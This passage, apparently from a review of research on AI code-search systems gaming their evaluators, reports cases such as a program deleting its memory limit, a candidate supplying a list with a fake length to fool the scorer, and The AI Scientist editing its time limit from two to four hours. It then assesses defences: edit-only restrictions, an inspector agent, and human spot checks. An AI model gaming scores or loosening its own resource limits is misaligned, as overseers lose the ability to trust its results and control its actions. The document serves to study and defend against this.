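Cheng and colleagues found that gaming was more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite the whole file than when it could only make edits. The program that deleted its memory limit and the one that didn't send all the data both came from full rewrites. The team advises starting with edits and allowing rewrites only when the search needs bigger changes. This is plausible, but they give no counts, so it's unclear how much the restriction helps.

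They also say that the search could not have deleted the memory limit through edits, because the limit could sit outside the editable part of the file. But a mutation did change protected code in the longer search by Poudel and colleagues, which used edits in OpenEvolve, one of the systems that Cheng and colleagues tested. Poudel and colleagues propose that the software should reject any edit outside the markers and that the prompt should include this rule.

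AlphaEvolve can't modify the user's evaluation function, yet its users still saw plenty of gaming. The exploit that used a list with its own definition of length worked without any change to the scorer, because the scorer had to handle an object that the candidate supplied.

Restrictions should prevent a system from changing its resource limits as well as its score. In one case, an experiment run by The AI Scientist hit a two-hour time limit, and the system edited the code to allow four hours instead of making the experiment faster. Its developers found such attempts easy to spot and block.

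### A second agent that inspects candidates

Ishibashi and colleagues built an inspector into Vesper, the system that found a better circle packing than OpenEvolve with fewer candidates. After the scorer runs a program, the inspector, a second agent, reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper doesn't use rejected programs as parents.

The team ran Vesper with and without the inspector, using two models to write the programs. In some runs, the writing agent could look up past attempts in a database. The table shows the share of programs the inspector rejected, averaged over two runs, and the best valid score from either run.

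| Model writing the programs | Database | Rejected | Best score with inspector | Best score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

The paper says that the inspector improved the stronger model's results, but in these figures the model tied once and did worse three times with the inspector than without it. The inspector did keep out some absurd results. Without it, the stronger model's top recorded score was over 10 billion. The team removed such results afterwards by ignoring any score above 3, which takes far less compute than having an agent read every program. Inspection also used part of the token budget, so the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer programs.

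An inspector might still be worth using against exploits that raise the score only slightly, because a simple limit would miss them. Nobody has reported an audit of this inspector's decisions, so it may have rejected some legitimate programs and accepted some exploits.

Ishibashi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models game their scorers more. The inspector was always gpt-5.1-codex-mini, so in the rows with no rejections it was judging programs written by the same model and may have missed the kinds of exploits it was prone to write. The weaker model probably did write fewer crude exploits, since its runs without an inspector also recorded no impossible scores. But the comparison covers one task, with only two runs per setting.

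A different model used as the inspector can still have the same blind spots. In Zhou's experiment, training against one judge also led a mixed panel to accept more wrong answers. The experience with ACES suggests that what the inspector can see matters more than which model it is. An inspector that reads only a program's code and comments can be misled by them, but one that can also count the scheduled transactions or stored tokens can check the code and comments against those counts.

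AlphaEvolve's interface uses a similar agent earlier, before a run starts, to check the user's set-up for weaknesses that have led to gaming in the past. The study of the mathematicians calls this a valuable safety net and reports that it caught common problems, but gives no figures. Gaming was still common during the runs, which would be expected if the agent works mainly from a list of known patterns.

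### Human spot checks

People noticed many of these exploits because something looked odd. Poudel and colleagues saw a score too close to perfect, and Bird and Layzell looked at the circuit's output instead of its score. One mathematician using AlphaEvolve said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

The mathematicians rarely read the programs, which could exceed a thousand lines. They looked at the constructions the programs produced, often as pictures, and checked whether the score was rising believably. In *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), a study in algebraic geometry, AlphaEvolve's users could also tell when an apparently perfect score came from a weak set of tests or a defect in the scoring.

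Spot checks can reveal exploits that nobody anticipated, which a fixed rule can't do, but people tend to investigate mostly spectacular results. A program that kept 20% of the tokens instead of the permitted 12% might have gained a few points and looked like ordinary progress. The team would have had no reason to inspect it, whereas the length check would have rejected it immediately.

### How often searches game their evaluators

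The 26 cases in *AI Finds A Way* show that gaming happens with both judges and scorers, and the paper often identifies the exact line of code or the comment responsible. The cases can't be used to estimate how often gaming happens, because Dharna and colleagues picked them for being surprising and instructive. The collection leaves out searches that went well and exploits that nobody noticed.

The few available counts differ widely. Two of Poudel and colleagues' four searches ended with a program that kept every token, and 2 of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the one-transaction trick. Vesper's inspector rejected between 0% and 16.6% of programs on a single task. These figures have different units, and each depends on the loophole, the model and the length of the search. The study of AlphaEvolve's users had records of all 2,300 experiments and could have provided a much better estimate, but it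 doesn't report how many involved gaming.
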